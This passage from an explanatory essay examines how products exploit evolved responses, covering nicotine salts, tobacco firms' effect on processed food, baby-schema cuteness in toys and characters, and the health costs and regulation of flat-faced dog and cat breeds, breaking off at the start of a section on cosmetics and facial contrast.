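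Many e-cigarettes use nicotine salts, which manufacturers make by adding an acid to nicotine. The acid makes the vapor less harsh, so people can inhale a stronger dose, and Gearhardt and her co-authors report that more nicotine then reaches the blood. Acid lowers the share of free-base nicotine, whereas ammonia raises it. How much nicotine people get therefore seems to depend heavily on how much they can comfortably inhale, as well as on how easily each molecule crosses a membrane.

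Nicotine pouches sit between the lip and gum and deliver nicotine through the lining of the mouth, more slowly than smoke does. They don't burn, so they avoid most of the toxins in smoke, but evidence about their long-term effects is limited.

US regulation of these products has loosened. In May 2026, *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reported that new FDA rules could bring hundreds more vapes and pouches to market. Health groups sued in July, objecting that products can stay on sale while the agency considers them, after an initial check that doesn't examine their effect on public health (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA Complaint*, 2026). In September, the FDA said it was considering changes to the review process itself (FDA, 2026).

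Some companies used synthetic nicotine to avoid tobacco law until Congress extended the law to cover it in 2022. Others have since turned to nicotine analogues, such as 6-methylnicotine, which are chemically similar to nicotine but fall outside its legal definition. There is little evidence about how addictive these analogues are in people. When a rule names one molecule, companies can respond by looking for a close substitute, much as they responded to machine ratings by putting holes in filters.

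### What tobacco companies brought to food

R.J. Reynolds merged with the snack maker Nabisco in 1985. Philip Morris bought General Foods the same year and Kraft in 1988, and kept a large food business until 2007. The two tobacco companies were therefore among the largest makers of processed food in the United States for about two decades.

Fazzino's group, which developed the thresholds for hyper-palatable food, compared food brands owned by tobacco companies with other food brands between 1988 and 2001. The tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely to meet the threshold for fat and sodium, and 80% more likely to meet the threshold for carbohydrate and sodium. By 2018, hyper-palatable foods were common whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand.

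This fits the idea that tobacco companies spread their methods to food, but there are simpler explanations. They may have bought brands that were already salty and fatty because those brands sold well. Competitors could also have arrived at similar recipes through ordinary taste tests, without learning anything from tobacco companies. The evidence of a transfer is more direct for marketing. Gearhardt and her colleagues cite historical research on how Philip Morris brought its methods for marketing to racial and ethnic minorities into Kraft General Foods.

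Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) compare the products themselves and find five parallels:

| Parallel | Cigarettes | Ultra-processed food |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Nicotine at 1–2% by weight | Calibrated mixtures of refined carbohydrate and fat |
| Speed | Nicotine reaches the brain in seconds | Soft, refined food that digests quickly |
| Sensory design | Menthol, sugar, flavor capsules | Flavor bursts, bright colors, a loud crunch |
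| Availability | Packs that keep for months and fit in a pocket | Vending machines, drive-throughs, delivery apps |
| Misleading reformulation | Filters and "light" cigarettes | "Low-fat" and "sugar-free" products |

The parallel is strongest for sensory design, where people in the food industry have openly described their aims. On *60 Minutes*, a flavor developer at Givaudan, one of the world's largest flavor companies, said she wanted a burst of taste and then a finish that doesn't linger, "so that you want more of it." When the interviewer asked whether they were trying to create an addictive taste, her colleague replied, "That's a good word." This is good evidence of intent, though the interviewer suggested the word "addictive," and the exchange includes no measurement of whether a short finish makes people eat more.

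Cigarettes and sweets are less alike in dose. Cigarettes keep nicotine within a narrow range because both too little and too much put smokers off. Popular sweets, by the article's own figures, range from about 10% sugar in soda to 99% in hard candy. Each product may have its own bliss point for sugar, but people evidently don't need a particular concentration the way smokers need a particular dose.

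Food and cigarettes are also only loosely comparable in speed. Eating quickly makes people eat more, as the Dutch trial of food texture showed, but sugar takes minutes to reach the blood, while nicotine reaches the brain in seconds. Availability is weak evidence that a product is exploitative, since vending machines also sell bottled water.

Regulators can also separate the reward of smoking from most of its harm, by requiring companies to remove the nicotine from smoke or by letting them sell nicotine without smoke. This is harder with food, because the sugar and fat that make a cookie rewarding also supply most of its calories.

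For the same reason, "light" food may not fail the way "light" cigarettes did. Smokers made up for weaker smoke by inhaling more of it, but people in Hall's trial ate about the same weight of food on both diets. Adding vegetables or water to a ready meal could therefore well lead customers to eat fewer calories.

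## Infant-like features in toys, characters and products

If the usual account of cuteness is right, toy companies profit from an evolved response, as tobacco and food companies do, and have been adjusting their products to it for more than a century. Teddy bears contain no nicotine or calories, so toys are a good case for asking whether a company can exploit such a response without hurting anyone.

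### Lorenz's list

In 1943, the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain features of small children make adults feel tender and want to look after them. He called this set of features the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, translate his original list, which comes to roughly this:

- a relatively large, thick head
- a domed forehead, with a braincase much bigger than the face
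- large eyes, set below the middle of the skull
- short, thick limbs with large hands and feet
- a rounded body
- a soft, elastic surface
- round, protruding cheeks

Lorenz later added clumsy movement to his list of infant-like features. Researchers now usually include a small nose and mouth, which he drew but didn't list, and ignore everything below the neck.

Lorenz thought that an animal is cuter the more of these features it has and the stronger they are, much as gull chicks seem to add up the separate cues on a bill. The animal doesn't have to be young. His famous drawing pairs a child with a man, but the other pairs are all adult animals, such as a Pekingese and a hound. If he was right, a designer can make something cute without making it look much like a baby. However, Lorenz relied on his own visual judgment and took no measurements.

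### Editing babies' faces

Glocker, Langleben and colleagues published the standard test in 2009, in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*. They measured the faces of 40 babies in photographs, then edited 17 of the photographs. For each of the 17, they made a "high" version with a rounder face, higher forehead, bigger eyes and smaller nose and mouth, and a "low" version with the opposite changes. They kept every feature within two standard deviations of the average so that the faces still looked real.

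The analysis included 62 students who rated how cute each face was, from 1 to 5, and 44 others who rated how much they would like to take care of the baby. Students found the high versions cutest, followed by the unedited photographs and then the low versions. Men and women did not differ in this.

They did differ in how much they wanted to care for the babies. One way to express the size of an effect like this is to divide the average difference in ratings by how much that difference varies from person to person. A value of 1 means that about 84% of people lean in the same direction. The published statistics imply these values:

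| Versions compared | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High and low | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Unedited and low | 1.54 | 1.24 |
| High and unedited | 0.94 | 0.18 |

The last value for men could easily be due to chance. Making a face less babyish than normal clearly put men off, but making it more babyish had almost no benefit, even though they agreed it was cuter. This matters for toys because toymakers exaggerate babyish features. The experiment didn't test cartoon proportions, since the edited faces stayed within the normal range. The researchers also told students that they would see each baby in several versions, which may have encouraged them to look for differences.

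The same group then scanned the brains of 16 childless women as they looked at these faces. *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009) found that the high versions produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in anticipating rewards. The low and unedited versions did not differ significantly. Kawaguchi and Waller note that another group found no difference in two studies of mothers, so the evidence from brain scans is much weaker than the evidence from ratings.

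It is also uncertain how much of the response is innate. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014, *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*) found that children aged three to six looked longer at human, dog and cat faces edited in a similar way to look more babyish. But Michael and Haun (2025, *Cultural Variability in Baby-Schema Perception*) compared Germans with the Batek and the Temiar, two Indigenous communities in Malaysia. Germans chose the babyish faces as cuter and more likable, while the effect was weak or absent in the other groups. The Malaysian participants were also worse at telling the edited faces apart, so they may have missed the difference rather than been indifferent to it. Either way, people who grew up around cartoons and dolls may have learned part of the response.

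### Selection on the toy shelf

A picture of President Theodore Roosevelt after a hunt inspired the teddy bear at the start of the twentieth century. Early teddy bears looked fairly similar to real bears. Hinde and Barden (1985), in *The Evolution of the Teddy Bear*, measured the bears in an exhibition at the Cambridge Folk Museum and found that later ones had higher foreheads and shorter snouts. Forehead height correlated with year at 0.52 and snout length at −0.74, though snouts had stopped shrinking by the 1930s.

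Shops reorder the teddy bears that sell, so a feature that increases sales can spread much as a useful trait spreads through breeding. The shopkeeper doesn't need to know why those bears sell better, or even notice the feature. Suppose that half the bears in a shop have short snouts, that these sell 10% better than the others, and that each year's stock matches the previous year's sales. The ratio of short-snouted to long-snouted bears then grows by 10% a year. Short-snouted bears make up 72% of the stock after ten years, 87% after twenty and 95% after thirty.

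Reordering alone can't produce a bear with a shorter snout than any already on sale, so someone has to design one. Hinde and Barden point out that toymakers know what customers like, so new designs will tend to go further in the direction already selling. They also suggest that the bears can change people's tastes through fashion. If so, a bear that sells well in 1980 may partly match a preference that the bears of 1960 created.

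The museum had only about 15 bears. *Did Teddy Bears Culturally Evolve to Be Cuter?* (Borredon, Bulamac and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study with photographs of 250 bears from eight manufacturers, made between the 1900s and the 1980s. The researchers published their predictions in advance. Foreheads got higher, but the correlation was only 0.25. Eyes did not get significantly bigger, and heads did not get rounder.

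One explanation is that roundness had already reached its best level, like sugar at the bliss point. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because growth in a feature supports it while a lack of growth doesn't count against it. The sample may also be biased, since people are more likely to keep and photograph bears they find appealing. Winnie-the-Pooh is also hard to explain with the theory, because he has sold well even though the Pooh bear Hinde and Barden measured had such a low forehead that they left the bear off their graph.

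Mickey Mouse went through a similar change. For *Mickey Mouse Meets Konrad Lorenz*, Gould (1979) used calipers to measure drawings from three periods. Mickey's eyes grew from 27% to 42% of the length of his head, and his head from 42.7% to 48.1% of the length of his body. The artists drew his head as a circle, so they couldn't give him a bulging forehead and moved his ears back instead.

Three drawings are weak evidence about the cause. Mickey was mischievous and sometimes cruel in his early films and became much nicer, so the studio may have changed his face to suit his personality. Gould also describes a less wholesome mouse in the cartoons with more adult proportions, whose nose is 80% as long as his head. The artists seem to have used these proportions deliberately to show audiences whom to like, whereas the same trend could appear in toys without any such plan.

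### Who chooses the bear

Young children need care themselves, so it is odd that their toys should be designed to make people want to give it. Morris, Reddy and Bunting (1995), in *The survival of the cutest*, asked children to choose between bears with babyish features and bears with adult ones. East Carolina University's *Teddy Bears* gives the numbers:

| Age | Chose babyish bear | Chose adult-looking bear |
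|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 17 |
| 6 and 8 | 41 | 13 |

If four-year-olds had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so they may have preferred the adult-looking bears. Borgi's results suggest that children this young can see the difference, but they don't seem to want the cuter bear.

Morris and colleagues conclude that young children did not drive the teddy bear's evolution. The parents and grandparents who buy the bears more likely did, and their tastes differ from children's in other ways. The University of Montpellier's *What Your Teddy Bear Reveals About You and Your Relationship with Nature* reports that adults tend to favor classic brown bears, while children prefer colorful and unusual ones. PsyPost's *What makes a teddy bear comforting* reports that none of a bear's visual features correlated with how comforting it was. Softness and smell mattered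 more when people judged other people's bears.

A company that designs its bears according to what sells could therefore spend decades making their faces more appealing to adults without making the bears any better for the children who sleep with them. The harm is mild for toys, because a four-year-old can love almost any bear. AI developers also risk improving a system for the wrong people when those who rate its answers are not those who rely on them.

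### Cute cars and ice cream scoops

Designers also use the baby schema on things that people don't cuddle. Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011), in *Isn't It Cute*, edited pictures of 16 cars, making the headlights 20% bigger and the middle grille 20% smaller and changing the shape of the air intake. People rated the babyish cars slightly cuter (3.75 versus 3.49 on a seven-point scale), an effect of about half a standard deviation. The muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile was also more active when people first saw the babyish cars, but by the second viewing it responded about equally to both versions.

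However, Discover described a study of 38 cars in which the best-liked ones looked adult, dominant and angry rather than babyish. A smiling Toyota Prius ranked fourth from last in power. A carmaker testing designs for general appeal might therefore well choose an angry-looking one. Cuteness can also help sell cars, though it probably suits a Mini better than a BMW.

Some of the best-known evidence that cuteness makes people spend or eat more concerns whimsical cuteness, not the infant-like kind. *So Cute I Could Eat It Up* (Nenkov and Scott, 2014) studied "whimsical" products, which Schnurr (2019) describes as suggesting fun and playfulness rather than vulnerability. In one experiment, people served themselves ice cream with either a plain scoop or one shaped like a smiling woman. Those with the cute scoop took about 30% more, according to *Dawn*.

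The experiment had only 33 participants, so the true effect could be much smaller. It also doesn't support the idea that baby-like features make people indulgent. Earlier research had found that pictures of babies make people more careful, and Nenkov and Scott found extra indulgence only when a product did not bring babies to mind. Steinman (2014), in *So Cute I Could Eat it Up*, nevertheless applies the finding to a talking baby in advertisements for the stockbroker E*Trade, and suggests that the baby encourages reckless trading. It may, but the finding doesn't seem to apply to advertisements that show a baby, and Steinman gives no data on trades.

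Sanrio, the Japanese company behind Hello Kitty, regularly asks fans to vote on its cute characters. Hello Kitty fits the baby schema well, with a huge head and a tiny nose. But in a 2013 vote on characters based on food, a slice of salmon won. The runner-up, a listless egg yolk called Gudetama, became the bigger hit. Gudetama is round and soft, as the baby schema predicts, but much of its appeal comes from its laziness, which is not one of the features Lorenz listed.

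### Labubu

Labubu is a furry monster with big eyes, a round face and a wide grin full of pointed teeth. The artist Kasing Lung created it for a series of picture books in 2015, and the Chinese company Pop Mart began selling it as a toy in 2019. It became a global craze only after Lisa, a member of the Korean pop group Blackpink, showed hers off in April 2024. Pop Mart's revenue from Labubu and related characters rose from about 370 million yuan in 2023 to 3.04 billion in 2024.

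Labubu's face had hardly changed since 2019, so its cuteness can't explain why sales took off when they did. Fashion and a change of format explain the timing better. In late 2023, Pop Mart started selling Labubu as a plush charm that people could hang on a bag. Cuteness may still help explain why the toy could become fashionable at all. *Beyond the baby schema*, a 2026 study in Japan and the United States, found that people think an object is cuter when they see someone touching it, so a photograph of a star holding a doll might make the doll look cuter as well as more fashionable.

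Scarcity also mattered. Pop Mart's dolls often sold out, and resale prices climbed far above the shop price, then dropped when the company released more stock in 2025. The drop shows that resale prices partly reflected how hard the dolls were to get. It is weak evidence of how much people liked them, since extra supply lowers the price of almost anything. A better test of the design's appeal would offer unlimited numbers of the same doll, alongside versions with smaller eyes or a longer face, to people who had never heard of it.

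Pop Mart sells many of its dolls in "blind boxes", which hide the design until the customer has paid. In some Labubu series, one box in 72 contains a rare "secret" design. Someone who buys random boxes until they find it will need 72 on average, and 37% of people who buy 72 will still not have it. If this leads people to spend money they later regret, it mainly exploits their response to unpredictable rewards, as slot machines do. The dolls' big eyes may just make people want the first box.

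### When a cute product does harm

A stuffed bear triggers the response to babies without needing any care, and in that sense it exploits the response as a cuckoo does. But a bird that feeds a cuckoo loses its own young, while someone who buys a bear spends a few dollars and gets something they enjoy. In terms of the earlier example with 100 candidates, the cue costs the buyer almost nothing, so even a very intensive search for cuteness does little damage.

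This could change if cuteness made people accept drawbacks they would otherwise refuse. The evidence would be that buyers of the cute version of a product spend more, use it less carefully or regret it more often than buyers of a plain version. Nenkov and Scott's ice cream experiment provides a little evidence of this, though it measured one serving and not whether anyone was worse off. Scott and Nenkov later studied whether reminding adults of their responsibilities could reduce the effect.

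Products that prompt users to care for them are more worrying than products that only look as if they need care. Bandai's Tamagotchi, a virtual pet launched in 1996, beeped when it needed feeding and died if its owner neglected it. A company could turn the owner's caring response directly into money by charging for the food, or into time by having the pet plead when the owner tries to stop playing.

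Cute robots and AI companions could do this more persuasively. *Baby Schema in Infant Faces* cites an experiment in which adult faces with enlarged eyes and lips drew more help from strangers, so the effect isn't limited to babies. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* (2026) extends the idea to names and AI avatars. Neither paper is evidence that a cute avatar harms its users. To show that, researchers would have to give people the same assistant with a cute face and with a plain one, then compare how much they trusted its mistakes, confided in it and paid for it.

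Infant-like features can also harm something other than the buyer. An animal bred for a short snout can have trouble breathing, whereas toymakers can shorten a toy bear's snout as much as customers like without causing this problem.

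## Dogs and cats bred for flat, infant-like faces

Breeders have given some dogs and cats the same short snouts, big eyes and round heads that toymakers gave the teddy bear. According to *Dog breeds and conformations in the UK in 2019*, 17.6% of British dogs belong to a brachycephalic breed, one with a shortened skull and flat face, such as the Pug. *Owner Awareness, Motivation and Ethical Considerations in the Choice of Brachycephalic Breeds* notes that the French Bulldog has been the most popular registered breed in the United States since 2022.

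### How faces get shorter

Kennel clubs publish a written standard describing the ideal dog of each breed, and show judges reward the dogs that fit it best. Breeders want puppies from the winners, so a few judges' tastes can spread through a breed within several generations.

*Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health* (Packer, Hendricks and colleagues, 2015) collected the wording of breed standards for eight flat-faced breeds. The American Kennel Club wanted the Bulldog's face to be "extremely short", and the British club wanted it "relatively short". Neither set a minimum length. The American standard for the Boston Terrier gave only an upper limit, a muzzle no longer than about a third of the skull.

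*Beauty versus the beast* (Youens, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) notes that British breed standards also warn against exaggerations that harm health. Judges may give these warnings little weight. In a Swedish study, show judges thought that following the standard was essential even when it harms health, while owners, breeders and vets disagreed.

Buyers add to the pressure by paying more for extreme breeds. *A solution right under our nose?* (Youens, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of online advertisements in which puppies of these breeds cost £208 more on average than other puppies. Social media probably helps to sell them, because people can see a dog's face in a photograph but can't hear it snore.

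*Selective attraction to shorter muzzles in dogs is a hidden driver* (Bognár, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) compares the trend toward flatter faces to runaway selection, in which a preference makes a trait more and more extreme. In wild animals, this stops when the trait reduces survival or reproduction too much. Vets have largely removed that limit for dogs by operating on blocked airways, inseminating females that can't mate naturally and delivering puppies by caesarean.

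### What a short skull does to a dog

The main breathing disease is brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, or BOAS. As Packer and colleagues describe it, it develops roughly like this:

1. The bones of the face stay short, but the tongue, tonsils and soft palate (the flap at the back of the roof of the mouth) don't shrink to match, so they crowd the throat.
2. Many of the dogs also have narrow nostrils. Inside the nose, scrolls of bone keep growing until they touch each other, which leaves less room for air.
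3. The dog has to pull harder to get enough air. The suction strains the airway, and eventually the larynx may collapse.
4. Strong suction in the chest also disturbs the gut, so the dog may gag, regurgitate or vomit.

The signs of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS) are often severe by the age of one. Dogs cool themselves largely by moving air over the moist surfaces of the nose and mouth, so a dog with BOAS overheats easily and can die of heatstroke. Even happy excitement can leave it struggling for breath.

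A short skull also has shallow eye sockets, so the eyes bulge, the eyelids protect them poorly, and their surface ulcerates easily. Skin that would cover a longer muzzle gathers into damp folds, where infections start. Birth is difficult because the puppies have wide heads and, in breeds such as the Bulldog, the mother has narrow hips. In a survey of British breeders that Evans and Adams published in 2010, more than 80% of Bulldog, French Bulldog and Boston Terrier litters were born by caesarean.

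### How short is too short

Packer and colleagues measured how flat a dog's face is by dividing the length of its muzzle by the length of the rest of its head. They did this for 700 dogs of all kinds at a referral hospital, of which 70 had BOAS. Some of the breeds looked like this:

| Breed | Dogs | Median muzzle ratio | Share with BOAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pug | 32 | 0.08 | 88% |
| French Bulldog | 13 | 0.19 | 70% |
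| Shih Tzu | 13 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Bulldog | 16 | 0.22 | 63% |
| Cavalier King Charles Spaniel | 26 | 0.39 | 4% |
| Staffordshire Bull Terrier | 16 | 0.50 | 6% |

More than 80% of dogs with a ratio below 0.1 had BOAS, and no dog with a ratio of 0.5 or more did. For a dog of no particular breed with a 20-centimeter neck, the fitted equation predicts a risk of 69% at a ratio of 0.1 and 31% at 0.2. The researchers then repeated the study with 154 flat-faced dogs, mostly from breeders, and got risks of 68% and 32% at the same ratios.

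The diagnoses in the first study may be slightly unreliable. Half of the affected dogs had no formal diagnosis, and the researchers counted them as affected partly because they had narrow nostrils, which tend to come with a flat face. In the second study, a vet examined each dog before and after a five-minute walk, which is a better method, although the vet could see the dog's face.

Muzzle length is also only part of the explanation. The 13 Shih Tzus in the table had about the same muzzle ratio as the French Bulldogs but far less disease, though the sample is small. In *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)*, Liu, Troconis and colleagues (2017) found only a weak link between muzzle ratio and disease within one of the three most popular flat-faced breeds, and none within the other two. Muzzles vary so little within these breeds that a link would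 be hard to detect. *BOAS in the Boston Terrier* reports a clear link in that breed.

Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues examined 898 dogs from 14 other breeds in *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS* (2026). Only 11% of Pekingese and 17% of Japanese Chins breathed completely normally, but King Charles Spaniels did better than expected for dogs with such flat faces. Muzzle ratio, narrow nostrils and excess weight together explained just 20% of the variation in BOAS. So picking the longest-nosed Pug in a litter may not help much, though a dog with a muzzle much longer than any Pug's would probably breathe well.

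### Disorder rates and lifespans

VetCompass, a project at the Royal Veterinary College in London, collects anonymized records from ordinary British vets. *French Bulldogs differ to other dogs in the UK* (O'Neill, Packer and colleagues, 2021) used these records to compare 2,781 French Bulldogs with 21,850 other dogs. The French Bulldogs had about 31 times the odds of a BOAS diagnosis, 11 times the odds of inflamed skin folds and 9 times the odds of a difficult birth. They also had lower odds of some common problems, such as lameness. *English Bulldogs in the UK* (O'Neill, Skipper and colleagues, 2022) found that English Bulldogs had 19 times the odds of BOAS and 38 times the odds of inflamed skin folds compared with other dogs. These records probably miss many cases of BOAS, because an owner who thinks snorting is normal won't mention it to the vet.

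*Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs* (Teng, Brodbelt and colleagues, 2022) used VetCompass records of 30,563 dogs that had died. Life expectancy was 11.2 years for all dogs, 7.7 for Pugs, 7.4 for English Bulldogs and 4.5 for French Bulldogs.

The figure for French Bulldogs is almost certainly too low, because the breed's numbers had recently grown fast. Suppose half the dogs in a breed die at 2 and the other half at 12, for an average lifespan of 7 years. If annual births have grown tenfold in a decade, then ten dogs die at 2 for every one that dies at 12, and the average age at death is only 2.9. New French Bulldog registrations in Britain grew fourteenfold, from 2,771 in 2011 to 39,266 in 2020. *Demography and disorders of the French Bulldog population under primary veterinary care* (O'Neill, Baral and colleagues, 2018) reports that the median age of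 French Bulldogs at the vet's in 2013 was 1.3 years.

Estimates from other countries are higher. *Investigating the Life Expectancy at Birth of Companion Dogs in Portugal* gives 6.3 years, the lowest of the 20 most common foreign breeds there. *Health status and disease prevalences in French bulldogs in Germany* gives 8.3 years and cites a Swiss figure of 7.7. In 2024, McMillan and colleagues used a better method, which also counts dogs that are still alive, and found a median of 9.8 years for French Bulldogs in Britain, compared with 12.5 for all dogs. French Bulldogs therefore seem to live a few years less than dogs overall, rather than seven years less.

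### Persians and Scottish Folds

Flat-faced Persian cats have similar troubles, including noisy breathing, crowded teeth and tears that run down the face because the tear ducts are bent. People also have difficulty recognizing pain in flat-faced cats, according to research that Youens and colleagues cite. A flat face may therefore lead people to care for an animal as they would a baby, while making it harder for them to see when it needs care.

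A mutation in the gene TRPV4 makes the Scottish Fold cat's ears fold forward, so that its head looks rounder, but it also affects cartilage elsewhere in the body. Cats with two copies usually develop severe joint disease while young, and cats with one copy range from mildly affected to lame. Breeders avoid the worst cases by mating folded cats with straight-eared ones, which gives about half the kittens folded ears. In *Bred To Suffer*, Cant (2026) lists folded ears, flat faces and missing tails as features that can mean chronic pain.

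Breeders could give Persians longer noses and still have Persians, but they can't rid the Scottish Fold of joint damage and keep its folded ears, because the same mutation causes both.

### Baby faces and fashion

Dog owners often say they chose a flat-faced breed for its looks, and a flat face fits Lorenz's baby schema. But people who choose a Pug also get its size, its reputation and its low need for exercise, so their choice doesn't show that they wanted the face.

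Bognár and colleagues got around this by editing only the muzzle in profile photographs of mongrels. They asked 763 people from Western countries, mostly women who had owned dogs, to pick their favorite of four versions:

| Version of the muzzle | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| 15% shorter | 29.0% |
| 5% shorter | 37.7% |
| 5% longer | 23.4% |
| 15% longer | 9.9% |

People chose a shortened muzzle two-thirds of the time, but they seem to like slightly short muzzles best, rather than very short ones. Each dog's face was edited by a percentage toward an average flat or long face, so none of the pictures looked like a Pug.

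A 2025 survey by Youens and colleagues tested more extreme faces by showing 4,899 British adults AI-generated pictures of three breeds, each in a moderate, a typical and a "super extreme" version. People preferred the moderate version of each breed. Even those who had owned a flat-faced purebred gave the moderate Pug 6.5 out of 10 for attractiveness, the typical one 5.3 and the super extreme one 3.1. The survey may exaggerate this preference, since animal charities and vets helped recruit participants, and it asked how healthy and how ethically bred each dog looked.

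If both results are right, people like moderately short muzzles best, and today's Pugs have muzzles shorter than that. Buyers' taste for baby faces could explain why flat-faced breeds exist, but not why they became so extreme. Breed standards, show judges and a shortage of moderate Pugs to buy are more likely causes of the extreme faces.

Taste also can't explain the timing. French Bulldog registrations grew fourteenfold between 2011 and 2020, while people's response to babies did not change. The Pekingese, which has one of the flattest faces of any dog, used to be very popular in Britain, but few people there buy one now. Fashion explains these swings better. *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* (Packer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2019) reports a Danish study suggesting that French Bulldog owners often want the attention a distinctive or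 cute dog brings. Celebrity owners may have added to the demand, but celebrities follow fashions too, so it is hard to say how much of the growth they caused.

Bognár's survey gives some direct support for the baby schema. Among respondents with no strong feelings about flat-faced breeds, those who regarded the ideal dog as a child were more likely to choose short muzzles. But the researchers tested many such factors, so this result could be due to chance.

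### Happy owners, breathless dogs

Packer's 2019 survey covered 2,168 owners of Pugs, French Bulldogs and Bulldogs. Nearly 40% described breathing bad enough to suggest a blocked airway, but only 17.9% said their dog had a breathing problem. One in five dogs had already had surgery for a problem related to its shape, at a median age of about two. Yet 70.9% of owners said their dog was in very good health or the best possible health, and only 6.8% thought it less healthy than average for its breed.

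Owners may judge a dog against others of its breed, so if every Pug they know snorts, snorting seems normal. They may also find it painful to admit that they bought a dog that suffers. The survey recruited people through online breed groups, which probably attract enthusiasts. But in 2026 Youens and colleagues found a similar gap among owners of Pugs that a vet visited. By their owners' descriptions, 51% of these Pugs had a significant airway problem, while 29% of the owners agreed that their dog had trouble breathing.

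Packer's group reported in *Come for the looks, stay for the personality?* (2020) that 93% of owners were likely to want the same breed in future. In the Danish study, nearly a third of French Bulldog owners planned to get another, a much lower figure but still higher than for the other small breeds it covered.

Better information can help people who are harmed by cigarettes or snacks, but it may do nothing for a Pug. The buyer could know all about brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), willingly pay the vet's bills and love the dog, and the dog would still struggle to breathe. Breeders compete to satisfy buyers, and the dog has no way to influence which breeders succeed.

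Breeding a Pug may not make that particular Pug worse off, because a breeder aiming for longer muzzles would have produced a different dog. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. But the breeder could have produced a dog with a better life, and the buyer would probably have loved it just as much.

### Breathing tests and crossbreeding

The University of Cambridge and Britain's Royal Kennel Club run a scheme that grades dogs' breathing. An assessor listens to the dog's throat, has it trot or run for three minutes, and listens again. Grade 0 means no abnormal noise, grade 1 means noise heard only through a stethoscope, grade 2 means noise anyone can hear, and grade 3 means the dog struggles for breath or can't exercise.

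In 2026, the club began advising against breeding from dogs with grade 2 as well as grade 3. This would rule out many Pugs. Youens and colleagues graded 48 that had never had airway surgery, and half got grade 2 or 3. None got grade 0, so breeders who follow the advice will still mostly be mating dogs with mild BOAS. Only about a third of the Pugs in the study were registered with the club, and the test doesn't cover eye, skin or birthing problems.

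Crossbreeding changes the whole face at once. The same study compared Pugs with Jugs, which are crosses with Jack Russell Terriers, and Puggles, which are crosses with Beagles:

| | Pugs | Jugs | Puggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 51 | 51 | 48 |
| Average muzzle ratio | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Breathing grade 0 | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Eyelids that roll inward | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| Median vet costs per month | £42 | £10 | £10 |
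| Median purchase price | £1,075 | £500 | £600 |

Owners felt about equally close to all three kinds of dog. The vet who graded the dogs could see which were Pugs, and nobody has validated the scale for crossbreeds, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from bias alone. Crossing can also combine the parents' weaknesses. Pugs and Beagles both tend to get fat, and 38% of the Puggles were severely overweight. Most of the crosses were first-generation, so their puppies may vary more.

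The last row of the table is a problem for breeders, who can charge about twice as much for a Pug. Part of that premium is probably for the pedigree rather than the flat face, and a kennel club could change that part by registering crosses.

### Laws on breeding

The Netherlands has gone furthest in regulating muzzle length. Dutch law already banned breeding that harms the animals or their offspring, and in 2019 the government set a minimum muzzle ratio of 0.3. The American standard for the Boston Terrier sets a maximum of about the same ratio. Almost no Pug could meet the Dutch minimum, which is three standard deviations above the Pug average in Youens's sample. About four in five Jugs and Puggles would meet it if their ratios follow a normal distribution.

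An inspector can check such a rule with a tape measure, but it will exclude some flat-faced dogs that breathe well. It also applies only to breeding, so Dutch buyers can still import a Pug. The country's newer rule on cats is stricter. Since January 2026, people may not acquire a newly born cat with folded ears, though owners can keep those they already had.

In Norway, an animal protection group sued breeders, and Oslo District Court ruled in January 2022 that breeding English Bulldogs and Cavalier King Charles Spaniels broke the Animal Welfare Act. An appeal court upheld this only for Cavaliers, which often have heart disease and skulls too small for their brains. The Supreme Court agreed in 2023 but did not bar breeders from crossing Cavaliers with healthier dogs. Little evidence seems to have been published so far on whether dogs in either country have become healthier.

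Britain has no legal minimum muzzle length for dogs. A group of legal experts argues that anyone who breeds from a dog with grade 2 or 3 breathing could face prosecution under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, but no court has to accept that argument.

The European Union adopted its first common rules on the welfare of dogs and cats in June 2026, as Regulation 2026/1818 (Qué!'s *El nuevo reglamento europeo de bienestar animal para mascotas* (2026) gives the number). The rules came into force on August 30 and will mostly apply from August 31, 2028, though some duties start only in 2041, according to Euractiv's *Die erste EU-Verordnung zum Wohlergehen von Hunden und Katzen tritt in Kraft*. Negotiators had agreed in November 2025 to ban breeding for exaggerated features that seriously endanger health. The European Food Safety Authority's *Genetics, conformation and welfare in dogs and cats* explains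 that the European Commission may add further measures based on the authority's opinions. How much difference the law makes will depend on whether those measures include a limit that a Pug would fail.

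## Cosmetics and the cues of an attractive face

Makeup also exaggerates facial features, but the wearer, unlike a Pug, can choose the look and wash it off. Companies develop the lipstick, and each buyer decides how much to wear, often with other people's reactions in mind. Both the buyer and the people who see the wearer therefore evaluate the product.

### Facial contrast

In most faces, the eyes and lips are darker than the skin around them. Psychologists call this difference in lightness facial contrast, and later studies extended the term to differences in color. Russell (2009), in *A sex difference in facial contrast and its exaggeration by cosmetics*, measured it in photographs of 118 students without makeup. The formula amounts to

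contrast = (skin − features) / (skin + features)

where each number is an average brightness, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The women's skin averaged 157 and their eyes and lips 119, which gives a contrast of 38/276, or about 0.138. The men's averages were 147 and 114, which gives 0.126. If makeup darkens a woman's eyes and lips from 119 to 110 and leaves her skin unchanged, her contrast rises to 0.176.

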